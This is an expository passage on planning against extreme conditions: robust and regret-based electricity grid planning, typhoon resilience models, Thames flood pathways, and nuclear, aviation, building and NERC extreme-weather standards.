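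The design depends as much on how long a bad spell lasts as on how widely it spreads. With all six regions in the budget, the hydrogen stores can run their turbines at full power for 112 to 147 hours. That is about five to six days, close to the seven days in the uncertainty set. Bernecker and colleagues cite a German study by Ruhnau and Qvist in which scarcity lasted up to two weeks and the period with the largest energy deficit lasted up to nine weeks. A system built for a one-week spell might run out of hydrogen in the second week.

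In every case, the worst event included a week without wind or sun in the region of France, Switzerland and the Benelux countries, which Germany's region depends on for imports. But much of the extra storage goes to other parts of Europe, including the Nordic and Baltic countries. The cheapest plan for Europe as a whole would therefore need a way to share its costs, and in Norway and Sweden some people already blame exports for high electricity prices.

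### Planning investments for California

In the European model, planners make all investments before they know the weather. Real planners can build some things now and others in ten years, when future demand and costs are clearer. Mantegna and colleagues include these later investments in the second stage. Two Californian electricity suppliers, Sonoma Clean Power and Peninsula Clean Energy, helped fund their study.

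Grid planners usually run a separate model for each scenario, as if that scenario were certain. This can make them miss a good compromise. Suppose plan A costs 10 in one scenario and 100 in another, plan B costs 100 and 10, and plan C costs 20 in both. A is cheapest in the first run and B in the second, so planners would never choose C, although it avoids both expensive outcomes.

A model that considers the scenarios together can find plan C, but ordinary planning models for a whole state already take hours or days to solve. Column-and-constraint generation would have to solve such a model repeatedly. Mantegna and colleagues reduce the work by giving uncertain costs and other uncertainties separate budgets.

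Uncertain costs are easier to handle because they do not affect which plans are feasible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore allows the order of the worst case and the planner's response to be reversed without changing the result, which merges the two stages into one linear program. Demand and the availability of technologies do affect feasibility, so the model includes a scenario for every permitted combination of their values. If three of ten such quantities can take their worst values at once, there are 120 scenarios, each with its own copy of the later decisions. Mantegna and colleagues consider this practical for about five to ten quantities.

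Modelling an unavailable technology as one with an enormous price turns everything into a cost, but it could make every technology unaffordable at once, even with an uncertainty budget of one. The easier version of the budget allows partial deviations, so a single deviation can be spread across all the technologies, and a small fraction of an enormous price is still prohibitive.

In tests on the data that California's regulator uses in its planning model, the split budget gave similar results to the standard robust method with much less computing. Plans from both methods included more transmission lines than a plan based on a single forecast, which makes sense because a line can carry power from whatever the state builds later. The split budget leaves out some bad futures, such as those in which only costs go wrong but more of them do so than the split allows, and this makes its plans slightly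 less robust. Almost no real planning process uses either method yet.

### Planning against an imaginary attacker

Security researchers arrived at the same mathematics by studying attacks on networks. In a planner-attacker-defender model, the planner strengthens part of a network, the attacker destroys the parts whose loss would do the most harm, and the defender keeps the rest running as well as possible. The attacker's move corresponds to the worst case in two-stage robust optimisation, and the defender's to redispatch.

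Fang and Zio, in *An Adaptive Robust Framework for the Optimization of the Resilience*, use such a model to prepare for typhoons. They place a 24-node power network and a smaller gas network on a map of the Chinese coast near Xiamen. The networks depend on each other because some gas compressors need electricity and one group of generators burns gas. They measure resilience as the share of demand that the networks meet until all repairs are complete, averaged over power and gas.

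Storms do not choose their targets, as Kenneth Arrow's objection to minimax implies. An attacker who can cut any ten lines might choose ten that no single storm could reach. Fang and Zio therefore make unlikely failures use up more of the attacker's budget. From the wind speed at each tower, they estimate the probability p that a line fails in a given hour. Its failure then costs −log₂ p units:

| Chance that the line fails | Cost to the attacker |
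|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3 |
| 0 | infinite |

With a budget of 3, the attacker can cut either one line with a 12.5% chance of failing or three lines with a 50% chance each. If failures are independent given the wind, both events have a probability of one in eight. Each hour's budget therefore excludes combinations of failures below a certain probability.

In one typhoon scenario, the worst case cuts 13 lines and reduces resilience to 0.880. Spending $40 million to strengthen four lines raises it to 0.970, so the lost service falls from 12% to 3%. Three of the four lines serve places that the gas network depends on. A power company that considers only its own customers gives these three lines a low priority. When money is short, this choice slightly improves the power network's resilience but makes the gas network's much worse.

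The budget in this example is 0.026, so a line can fail only in an hour when its chance of failing is at least 98%. The "worst case" is therefore close to the storm's expected effect, and the plan might still fail in a less likely storm. Fang and Zio set the budget at 1.5 for another typhoon.

The best plan for a small budget is not always part of the best plan for a larger one. In another typhoon scenario, two of the lines in the $40 million plan are not in the $60 million plan. A company that expects more money next year should therefore plan for the full amount before it begins work.

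*Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) restricts the imaginary attacker more physically, using an uncertainty set of hurricane paths, each of which determines which lines fail. This accounts for common-cause failures directly, because lines near the same path fail together.

### Whether robust plans are too cautious

The usual objection to robust optimisation is that it makes customers pay for protection against events that may never happen. Against Soyster's version, the objection is often right. Allowing for later adjustments makes plans cheaper without leaving out any of the conditions, and a budget saves more by leaving out the least plausible combinations. (Minimax regret, described earlier, is another way to avoid excessive caution.)

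An uncertainty budget assumes that at most G of n uncertain quantities go badly wrong together. The formula exp(−G²/2n) gives an upper limit on the probability that a design fails despite this budget, but the limit is useful only when there are many independent quantities, such as a hundred machines with unrelated faults. For a budget of three of Europe's six weather regions, the limit is 47% even if their weather were independent, which is almost no guarantee. Choosing the size of that budget therefore means deciding how much protection Europe should pay for.

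Distributionally robust optimisation makes use of partial knowledge of the probabilities. The planner specifies a set 𝒫 of probability distributions that might be correct and minimises the expected cost under the worst of them:

minimise over x: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[cost(x, u)]

If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary expected cost rule. If it contains every distribution over the uncertainty set, the worst one puts all its weight on the most damaging condition, and the result is ordinary robust optimisation. Between these extremes, 𝒫 might contain all distributions with a given mean and spread, or all those close to the historical record.

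The operator of the 100 wind farms might know only that the total shortfall has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 MW. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the chance that the shortfall reaches R is at most 50²/(50² + R²). A reserve of 218 MW keeps this chance to at most 5%. If the operator also knew that the shortfall was normally distributed, 82 MW would be enough, so not knowing the shape adds 136 MW to the reserve.

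This method still assumes that the true distribution is in the set. The standard deviation of 50 MW is correct if the farms are independent and each is always 5 MW above or below its forecast. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the standard deviation is 165 MW, and a reserve of 218 MW no longer guarantees the 5% limit. An operator with thousands of past forecast errors can measure that correlation fairly well. A planner preparing for a windless week across the whole of Europe has less data, because 40 years of records contain only 40 Januaries, and has to decide how far to trust them.

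## Choosing between plans by least regret

Planners who do not trust any probabilities for 2050 can still use minimax regret, which selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity grid and plans its expansion, calls the rule "least worst regret" and has used it to decide which power lines to start building and how much generating capacity to buy.

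### Which power lines to start now

When the lines out of a windy region are full, NESO pays wind farms there to switch off and power stations elsewhere to replace their output. A new line reduces these "constraint costs", but it may be unnecessary if more wind farms are never built.

NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes the procedure. For each energy scenario, analysts add possible lines to a model of the electricity market one at a time, until they find the best combination and the best year for each line to open. If a line should open at its earliest possible date in every scenario, NESO recommends keeping to that date. If the earliest date is best in only some scenarios, the analysts compare regrets. They decide only what to do in the coming year, either keeping the earliest date or letting it slip by up to three years.

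NESO illustrates this with two lines and three scenarios. Costs are in millions of pounds.

| Lines kept to their earliest date | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 |
| Second only | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 |
| Both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 |
| Neither | 47 | 68 | 150 | **15** |

The lowest costs in the three scenarios are 47, 65 and 135, so delaying both lines has regrets of 0, 3 and 15. NESO would delay both. Minimax would keep the second line to its earliest date, because its worst cost of 140 is the lowest. (The example is useful only for the arithmetic. NESO also lists the best opening years in each scenario, and by that list the first scenario calls for both lines as early as possible, which is the most expensive choice in the table.)

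Sometimes a single scenario is enough to justify a line. When this happens, NESO's analysts examine what drives the result, and may cut early spending on the line or downgrade it. They also repeat the calculation with different weights on the scenarios to see whether the choice changes. The companies that run local networks share a tool that can also calculate least worst regret (De Corato and Kaloudas, 2025, *Enhancing the Real Options CBA tool*).

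### How much capacity to buy

The British government holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. NESO recommends how much capacity to buy. If it recommends too little, the regret is mostly the value of the electricity customers go without. If it recommends too much, the regret is the cost of the unneeded capacity.

NESO still uses the rule for these auctions, but no longer relies on it alone. For 2026 it recommended buying 5.0 GW for delivery in 2027/28, on top of earlier purchases, and 41.4 GW for 2030/31. The 5.0 GW includes a 0.4 GW "risk premium" that NESO added to the result of the regret calculation. In July the energy minister adopted both figures in *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026).

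NESO added the premium, as it had in 2025, to keep supplies about as reliable as before while it changes its method. It has been moving uncertainties such as demand out of its list of scenarios and into statistical simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios for the regret calculation. The government's independent experts accept the premium as a temporary fix. In the energy department (DESNZ)'s *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), they ask NESO to explain how the method will become fully statistical and call for formal criteria for such premiums.

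It is less certain that planners will keep using the rule for power lines. The 2025 procedure applies to an interim network plan that was due by the end of June 2026. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reports that the first full plan should follow by the end of 2028. NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) describes a different procedure for that plan. Planners assemble whole network designs, keep the most economical ones, and rank these by their effects on the environment and communities and by how easy they are to build and operate. They then compare the shortlist by cost-benefit analysis.

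### A few extreme scenarios decide

Removing scenarios can greatly affect the answer because a few extreme ones usually determine it. Van der Pol and colleagues (2017), whom Anderson and Zachary cite, applied minimax regret to flood defences. The simpler, invented example below uses a dike to show why extreme scenarios have so much influence.

Suppose a dike has the best height for today's sea level by van Dantzig's formula, with the costs used earlier: €200 million per metre, and a B of 0.3 m. The sea will either stay where it is or rise by a metre, and for simplicity any rise happens at once. If the dike ends up δ metres higher than the best height for the actual sea level, its regret in millions of euros is

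200δ + 60[exp(−δ/0.3) − 1]

The first term is the extra construction cost, and the second is the change in expected damage. A dike that is too low has a negative δ.

| Height added now | Regret if the sea stays | Regret if it rises by 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1,422 million |
| 0.63 m | €73 million | €73 million |
| 1.00 m | €142 million | €0 |

The rule adds 63 cm, more than half of the possible rise, because a dike that is too low costs much more than one that is too high. The result does not depend on how likely each scenario is. A third scenario with a rise of 50 cm would not change the added height, but one with a rise of 2 m would increase it to 1.43 m.

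Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If regrets are suitably well behaved and the planner is choosing a single quantity, such as a height, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer. With n quantities, n + 1 scenarios are enough. They also found that the British capacity recommendation of 2015, which used 19 scenarios, was determined by the two most extreme ones alone. Planners could have revised the other 17 without affecting the recommended figure, provided none became more extreme than those two. After seeing this analysis, the grid operator tested its 2017 recommendation more thoroughly, and the tests supported the figure. The expert panel raised the concern again in 2021.

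One remedy is to rank the scenarios without giving them exact probabilities. Planners might agree that a 2 m rise is no more likely than a 1 m rise. They then choose the plan with the smallest expected regret under the worst probabilities that the ranking allows. For the dike, this reduces the added height from 1.43 m to 1.32 m. If they agree that a 2 m rise is at most a tenth as likely as a 1 m rise, the added height falls to 0.98 m. The remedy therefore works best when planners will make fairly strong claims about probabilities, which many of them wanted to avoid.

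### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret can also change its answer when someone adds an option that loses. Suppose two plans have these costs in two scenarios:

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | **5** | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | **6** |
| C | 20 | 0 | – | 20 |

With only A and B available, A is chosen because its maximum regret is 5 and B's is 6. Adding plan C, which costs nothing in the second scenario, raises A's regret in that scenario from 5 to 10. B is then chosen, although neither A nor B has changed and C is not chosen.

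A company that stands to gain from B would have reason to propose C. Anderson and Zachary show that if a plan is the cheapest in any one scenario, someone can make it win by adding a suitably designed option. They suggest measuring regret against the median plan in each scenario instead of the best one, because a single artificial option has less effect on the median. They also prove that a broad class of rules based on ordinary regret can avoid the problem only by minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who want to use regret without probabilities therefore have to control who can add options to the list.

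NESO is mistaken in describing least worst regret as treating every scenario as equally likely. Suppose three plans cost (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) in two scenarios. Least worst regret selects the middle plan, because its largest regret is 6 and the others' is 10. Yet whatever the probabilities, one of the other two plans has an expected cost of 5 or less. Equal probabilities therefore do not justify the middle plan, though it may still be a sensible choice for someone who badly wants to avoid a cost of 10.

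### Why planners keep the rule

These faults are well known, and planners have reasons to tolerate them. Regret cancels costs that are the same for every plan, so electricity planners don't have to estimate, for example, what hydrogen pipes would cost. The rule is also cautious, which suits an operator that would take the blame for a blackout. (The expert panel points out that NESO doesn't pay for excess capacity, although it found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position.)

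Perhaps the best reason to choose by least regret is that a fixed procedure protects planners from accusations of favouritism. A decision about a power line can be worth a lot to particular firms. If planners had to state that one energy future had a 40% chance and another 15%, every firm that lost money would dispute the numbers. Least regret doesn't require these probabilities, but firms can still dispute the list of scenarios, and two of them may matter more than all the others.

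NESO commissioned a study of alternatives for its new network plan. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, recommend "robust Bayesian analysis", which calculates expected costs under many different sets of probabilities and counts how often each plan is cheapest. They tested it on 32 combinations of five projects. Least worst regret selected the combination of all five, which was cheapest under 99.4% of the probability sets. When Palmer and colleagues raised the cost of that combination by £10 million (0.04%) in one scenario, least worst regret dropped one project.

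This reversal is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. The two combinations cost almost the same, so any method that picks a single winner can switch between them, and the Bayesian method switched too. The Bayesian method has the advantage of showing how close the two were, since the new winner was cheapest under only 57% of the probability sets. That percentage depends on which probability sets the analysts try and how often they try each one, so it is not a 57% chance that the choice is right.

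### Searching for conditions in which a plan fails

Planners can avoid picking scenarios by hand if they combine regret with robust optimisation. They use the two-stage model described earlier, but subtract the cost of the best plan for each condition:

minimise over x: max over u in U of [min over y of cost(x, u, y) − best(u)]

Here best(u) is the lowest cost a planner could have achieved by knowing u in advance. In the earlier example with a northern and a southern power station, starting both has a regret of €10,000 if the wind drops in either region, because one station would have been enough. If the forecast is right, the regret is €20,000, because neither was needed. Starting both is still the best plan, but the worst condition for it is now an hour in which nothing goes wrong. The search therefore covers conditions in which money is wasted as well as those with shortages. It also takes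 more computing, because the best plan has to be found for each new condition. Adding decoys is harder, since the model already considers every feasible plan. The edges of the uncertainty set still strongly influence the answer, however.

Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan instead of a rule for choosing one. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, mark those in which it performs unacceptably, and look for what they have in common. In an invented example, a pumping station fails in 80 of 1,000 futures, and in 70 of those the heaviest rain has increased by more than 20% and the ground has sunk by more than 30 cm. Planners can then judge roughly how plausible that combination is and discuss what it would cost to cope with it, without having to estimate a probability for every future.

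Timmermans, van Druten and colleagues (2020), in *Polder pumping-station for the future*, applied this approach to a Dutch pumping station from 1940 that needed renovation. It drains a polder 4 m below the neighbouring lake. They combined eight climate scenarios with six electricity price scenarios and simulated 500 designs in each of the 48 futures. They then used machine learning to rank the uncertainties and design choices by their influence on water levels, energy use, ecology and cost. The price data limited them to five years, and their reference weather also came only from 2011 to 2015. Five years are unlikely to include a rare cloudburst, so the study is better evidence that the method is practical than that any one design is safe.

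Timmermans and colleagues distinguish a design that performs acceptably in many futures from one that engineers can change later. A pump house with room for extra pumps is the second kind. It costs slightly more today, but engineers can wait until the rainfall trend is clearer before deciding whether to add the pumps.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of such decisions. Planners work out how far conditions can change before the present defences become inadequate. They then set a trigger point early enough to leave time to build the next defence.

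In an invented example, a barrier works until the sea has risen by 90 cm, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea could rise by as much as 15 mm a year, it could rise 45 cm in those 30 years, so planning must start once it has risen by 45 cm. The sea reaches that level after 30 years if it rises 15 mm a year, and after 90 years if it rises 5 mm a year. If the new barrier costs €5 billion and money earns 3% a year, waiting 30 years reduces its present cost to €2.1 billion, and waiting 90 years reduces it to €0.35 billion.

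The best-known plan of this kind is the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012. The Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. The agency expected water levels to rise by about 90 cm by 2100 but also prepared for as much as 2.7 m. Building for 2.7 m at once would have been very expensive and probably unnecessary. The plan instead starts with maintaining and raising the existing walls, and leaves open whether to improve the present barrier or build a new one further downstream.

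The agency monitors the sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes and several other indicators, and it reviews the plan regularly. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let operators keep the barrier open during smaller surges. In its 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for raising those walls from 2065 to 2050. It intends to choose the long-term solution by about 2040 and have it working by 2070.

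### When waiting is unsafe

The present barrier already protects London from the next storm. The plan postpones only the response to sea level rise, and that rise is slow and easy to measure. A trigger based on rare surges would work much less well, because a century of records may not show that surges have become more severe, and the first clear sign could be a flood.

Waiting and adapting is better than building for the worst now if the warning comes early enough to respond and the present defences stay adequate in the meantime. Waiting then saves interest and lets planners learn how much protection they need. But if the sea in the example above rose by 25 mm a year after the trigger, it would rise 75 cm before the new barrier opened, and the old one would be inadequate for the last 12 years of the wait. Planners can set an earlier trigger to allow for this, but they would then build sooner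 in every other future too.

Some failures, such as the collapse of a power grid, leave no time to adapt, so engineers have to prepare for them. Irreversible harm, such as the loss of a town to flooding, is also a reason to act early, because planners cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

Building can be irreversible too, because planners can't recover the money spent on an unnecessary barrier. They have to compare that mistake with failing to build a barrier that is needed, and they can often avoid both by paying to keep an option open. For example, the Thames planners need land beside the river for higher walls. If developers build flats on it first, raising the walls in 2050 may be far more expensive or impossible.

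## How regulation writes adverse conditions into binding rules

A company that skips a precaution saves money until the rare event happens, and then much of the damage falls on other people. Regulators therefore legally require preparation for adverse conditions. They can specify an extreme event and require a margin beyond it, require a system to survive any single failure (as the N-1 criterion does), set a safety factor, or limit the probability of failure (as current Dutch flood law does). The most developed examples of each form come from the rules for nuclear plants, aircraft and buildings.

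### The worst event on record at a nuclear site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets general design criteria for reactors in Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. Criterion 2 requires safety equipment to keep working through earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods and tsunamis. Designers start from the most severe event reported for the site and its surroundings, and add "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the historical data. They must also combine the event's effects with those of normal operation and accidents, and consider how important each safety function is. At a river site, for example, they might assume that the storm that caused the flood has also cut the plant off from the grid, and they would protect the reactor's cooling pumps better than its offices.

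NRC guidance sets the size of the margin because the criterion does not. For floods, engineers have used the probable maximum flood described earlier. For tornadoes, guidance from 2007 sets wind speeds that have about a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring each year, up to 230 miles per hour in the central United States. Engineers therefore often work from a probability, although the regulation still refers to the worst event in history.

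This vagueness let the methods improve for half a century without a change to the text. Plants that already have a licence have benefited less, because they generally keep their original design events unless the NRC orders a change. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC made American plants recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and at many sites the new flood levels were higher than the original ones. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 against a general requirement to protect plants against the recalculated hazards, leaving protection to be decided plant by plant.

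The criteria may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within 18 months, by November 2026.

### Surviving any single failure

Other criteria in Appendix A require a reactor's main safety systems to work even if one component fails. The designer assumes that a large pipe break causes the reactor to lose cooling water, that grid power is also lost, and that the most harmful single failure occurs, such as a diesel generator not starting. The emergency cooling must still be sufficient. A plant therefore needs at least two sets of cooling equipment, each with its own pump, generator and controls, and each able to cool the reactor alone.

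The sensors that trigger a reactor shutdown often come in groups of four, and the reactor shuts down when any two detect danger. If one sensor is out for maintenance and another fails, the remaining two can still trigger a shutdown. Requiring two sensors also prevents a single faulty one from shutting down the reactor.

The rule also affects daily operation. When one set of emergency cooling equipment is out of service, the plant temporarily fails the test, and a typical American licence gives the operator 72 hours to repair the equipment before the reactor must shut down. Grid operators must also restore their N-1 margin after losing a line.

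Like N-1, the single-failure test does not account for how likely each component is to fail, so regulators need separate requirements for quality and testing. In 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, an alternative set of rules for new reactors that relies more on probabilistic analysis. The older rule also does not specify when to assume that a pipe or other passive part of a fluid system fails. A footnote still describes those conditions as "under development", more than 50 years after the government adopted the criteria.

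### A fixed factor for aircraft structures

American regulations specify the manoeuvres and gusts that designers must use to calculate an airliner's limit load, which is the highest load they expect it to meet in service. In a sharp pull-up, for instance, the wings must be able to carry at least 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The structure must bear the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking. The wings of a 200-tonne aircraft must therefore carry at least 500 tonnes in the pull-up without harmful bending and 750 tonnes without breaking.

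Manufacturers build close to this factor because extra strength adds weight. When Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe in 2006, one broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, roughly 3% short of the requirement, and Airbus had to strengthen the design.

A fixed safety factor is easy to check, and it covers unexpected gusts, weak metal and calculation errors. But the safety it provides depends heavily on how well engineers know the load. Suppose a part can carry exactly 1.5 times its limit load, and its highest lifetime load follows a normal distribution whose mean is the limit load. If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, the part breaks about once in 3.5 million lifetimes. If it is 20%, the part breaks about once in 160. The factor works in aviation largely because engineers have decades of data on airliner loads, so applying it to a new kind of machine without such data would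 not provide the same safety.

### Probability targets for buildings and aircraft

European building codes try to correct for this by aiming at a probability. The basic Eurocode for structural design, EN 1990, measures safety by a reliability index. If the strength of a part R and the load on it E are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the index is

β = (μ_R − μ_E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

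The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin and failure. For an ordinary building, the code recommends an index of at least 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. For example, a column with a mean strength of 490 units and a standard deviation of 40 just meets the target if its mean load is 300 with a standard deviation of 30. If the load's standard deviation is actually 45, the index falls to 3.2 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 1,250. A building whose collapse would cause very serious harm, such as a grandstand, needs an index of 4.3.

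Most engineers don't calculate the index for each building. They multiply loads and divide strengths by standard factors, such as 1.5 for snow and wind, which committees have chosen so that most designs come close to the target. This resembles the aircraft rule, but the factors vary with the uncertainty of each quantity. The target of 1 in 14,000 is not a forecast, because it leaves out gross human error, which causes many collapses.

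Aircraft systems have a much stricter target. Under section 1309 of the American airliner regulations, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA added this ban to section 1309 in 2024, after years of relying on guidance.

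The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition exactly at this limit has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet.

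Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, and the result is reliable only if they correctly assume how failures combine and how serious each one is. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The ban on single failures therefore did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

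### Why spare parts are not enough

Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails with a probability of 0.001 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a badly written maintenance manual. If p is a channel's failure probability and s is the share of failures with a common cause, then

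P(both fail) = s p + [(1 − s) p]²

With s = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The system is 100 times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests. Adding more identical channels barely helps:

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
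| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

Once a system has two channels, money is better spent on reducing the shared causes of failure than on adding more copies. A less reliable backup can be an improvement if it is different enough from the first channel. Suppose the second channel uses another technology and fails five times as often, but only 1% of the first channel's failures also disable it. Both then fail about once in 67,000 times, which makes the system nearly seven times safer than one with two channels of the first type.

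In 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, because the cables of supposedly separate systems ran close together. The fire started when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks around cables and the flame ignited the sealing material. It damaged more than 1,600 cables. Operators kept the reactor cool with a pump that was not part of the emergency systems. The NRC later required plants to separate redundant safety equipment with fire barriers or distance.

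Appendix A counts several failures with one cause as a single failure, so in principle the test covers such fires, but in practice it covers only the shared causes that designers think of. Criterion 22 therefore also calls for diversity, such as detecting the same danger from both temperature and pressure, or using components that work on different principles.

Diversity is harder to achieve in software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with as many as eight failing on some inputs. Different people had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the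 problem. A backup program written by a second team may therefore fail on the same inputs as the original.

Defence in depth extends the idea from parallel channels to successive layers. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes five levels: preventing faults, catching those that occur, controlling accidents the plant was designed for, limiting the damage from worse ones, and protecting people outside the plant. If three layers each fail one time in 100 and are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a single flood can disable the cooling pumps, cut the power and block the evacuation road, so designers have to check the layers, as well as the channels, for common causes of failure.

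### From heat waves and cold spells to a planner's duty

American grid planners had to test many combinations of failures, but until recently no standard required them to do so for extreme heat or cold. In June 2023 the federal regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write one. FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (Order 896, 2023) cites at least seven major heat and cold events since 2011 in which operators had to cut off some customers. Some of these events came close to collapsing the grid. The existing standard did not require planners to fix weaknesses exposed by such weather or by other extreme events.

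FERC wanted to give planners little freedom to choose which weather conditions they plan for, because if neighbouring regions assume different conditions, each may count on importing power that the other will not have. FERC also rejected using a single weather event for the whole country, since a cold spell that is ordinary in Minnesota would be extreme in Florida.

NERC responded with standard TPL-008-1. Industry representatives voted the draft down twice before NERC's board adopted it in December 2024, according to RTO Insider's trade-press page *TPL-008-1*. The standard divides North America into 20 zones, and all the planning coordinators in a zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, the text of the standard, requires planners to consider at least 40 years of temperature data, ending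 no more than five years before they choose the events. Each event must also be among the 20 most extreme in the zone, measured by a three-day average of daily highs or lows.

Planners can take an event from a shared library. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) explains that its consultants used weather data from 1980 to 2022, and that planners may develop their own event if every coordinator in the zone agrees. The data will need to be extended regularly, because anyone who chooses an event in 2028 must use records that run to at least 2023.

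The condition is looser than it sounds. If the 20 most extreme events are separate cold spells, the mildest of them is a level that the zone reaches about once every two years. A zone that chooses it would comply with the standard but learn little about a once-in-40-years winter. (If overlapping three-day periods count separately, all 20 could come from a few severe spells, and the condition would be much stricter.)

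Using historical data is also awkward because experts at a 2021 FERC conference agreed that past weather no longer represents future conditions. When FERC (2025) approved the standard, it said it expected NERC to add future projections to the library, but the standard does not require planners to use them.

Once a zone has its two events, planners build a model of the grid for each one, called a benchmark case, with demand, power stations and lines adjusted for the temperature. They take power stations that would freeze or overheat together out of service in the model before running the N-1 test, which checks what happens if something else fails. This is a sensible way to handle common-cause failures. Planners also build a sensitivity case for each event by changing at least one assumption, such as demand.

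| What fails | In a benchmark case | In a sensitivity case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Corrective plan | Study of possible actions |
| One component | Corrective plan | Study of possible actions |
| Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Study of possible actions | Study of possible actions |

A corrective plan is required if the grid breaks any of the standard's limits, including those on voltages and line loads. The study is required only if the test shows instability, cascading failures or an uncontrolled break-up of the grid, and nobody has to carry out the actions it identifies. The standard leaves out most of the double failures that the ordinary planning standard includes.

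Even a corrective plan might not require anyone to build anything. Federal law does not let FERC or NERC order new lines or power stations through a reliability standard. If the grid loses one component in extreme weather, a planner may rely on cutting off customers, which the ordinary standard mostly forbids after a single failure, but must document the alternatives and ask state regulators for their views. If the grid fails the test under the extreme weather alone, the planner may rely on cutting off customers only temporarily, when circumstances outside its control delay a permanent solution.

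State utility regulators wanted a cost-benefit test for corrective plans, but FERC declined, partly because the law does not require one. So a planner who can choose between a new line and planned power cuts has no official figure for how much reliability is worth, which the Dutch method would provide. FERC also told NERC to include probabilistic methods if planners could feasibly use them, but the finished standard does not require any.

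Compliance comes in stages. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, confirms that TPL-008-1 took effect on 1 April 2026. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) gives the later dates in months from then:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Agree who is responsible for each task |
| April 2028 | Choose the events, build the cases and set the test criteria |
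| April 2030 | Complete the first assessment and any corrective plans |
| Every five years after that | Repeat the assessment |

An earlier draft from NERC would have given planners until 2031. In Ontario, each deadline falls three months later than in the United States, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*. The first results will arrive almost seven years after the order, and new lines could take many more years. The delay is understandable because the 62 coordinators and 204 planners in the United States must learn to model weather across whole regions, but the first assessments will not help the grid in the next three winters.

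Outsiders may find it hard to judge the results. Planners keep the results or give them to NERC and its regional bodies, but do not file them with FERC, according to FERC's *Supporting Statement*. State regulators see the corrective plans, and other companies responsible for the grid can request the assessments.

### Keeping power stations running in the cold

A grid that can withstand the loss of frozen power stations still needs others that keep working in the cold. After Winter Storm Uri in 2021, NERC wrote a separate standard, EOP-012, for power station owners. It has had three versions since 2023, and the latest took effect in October 2025.

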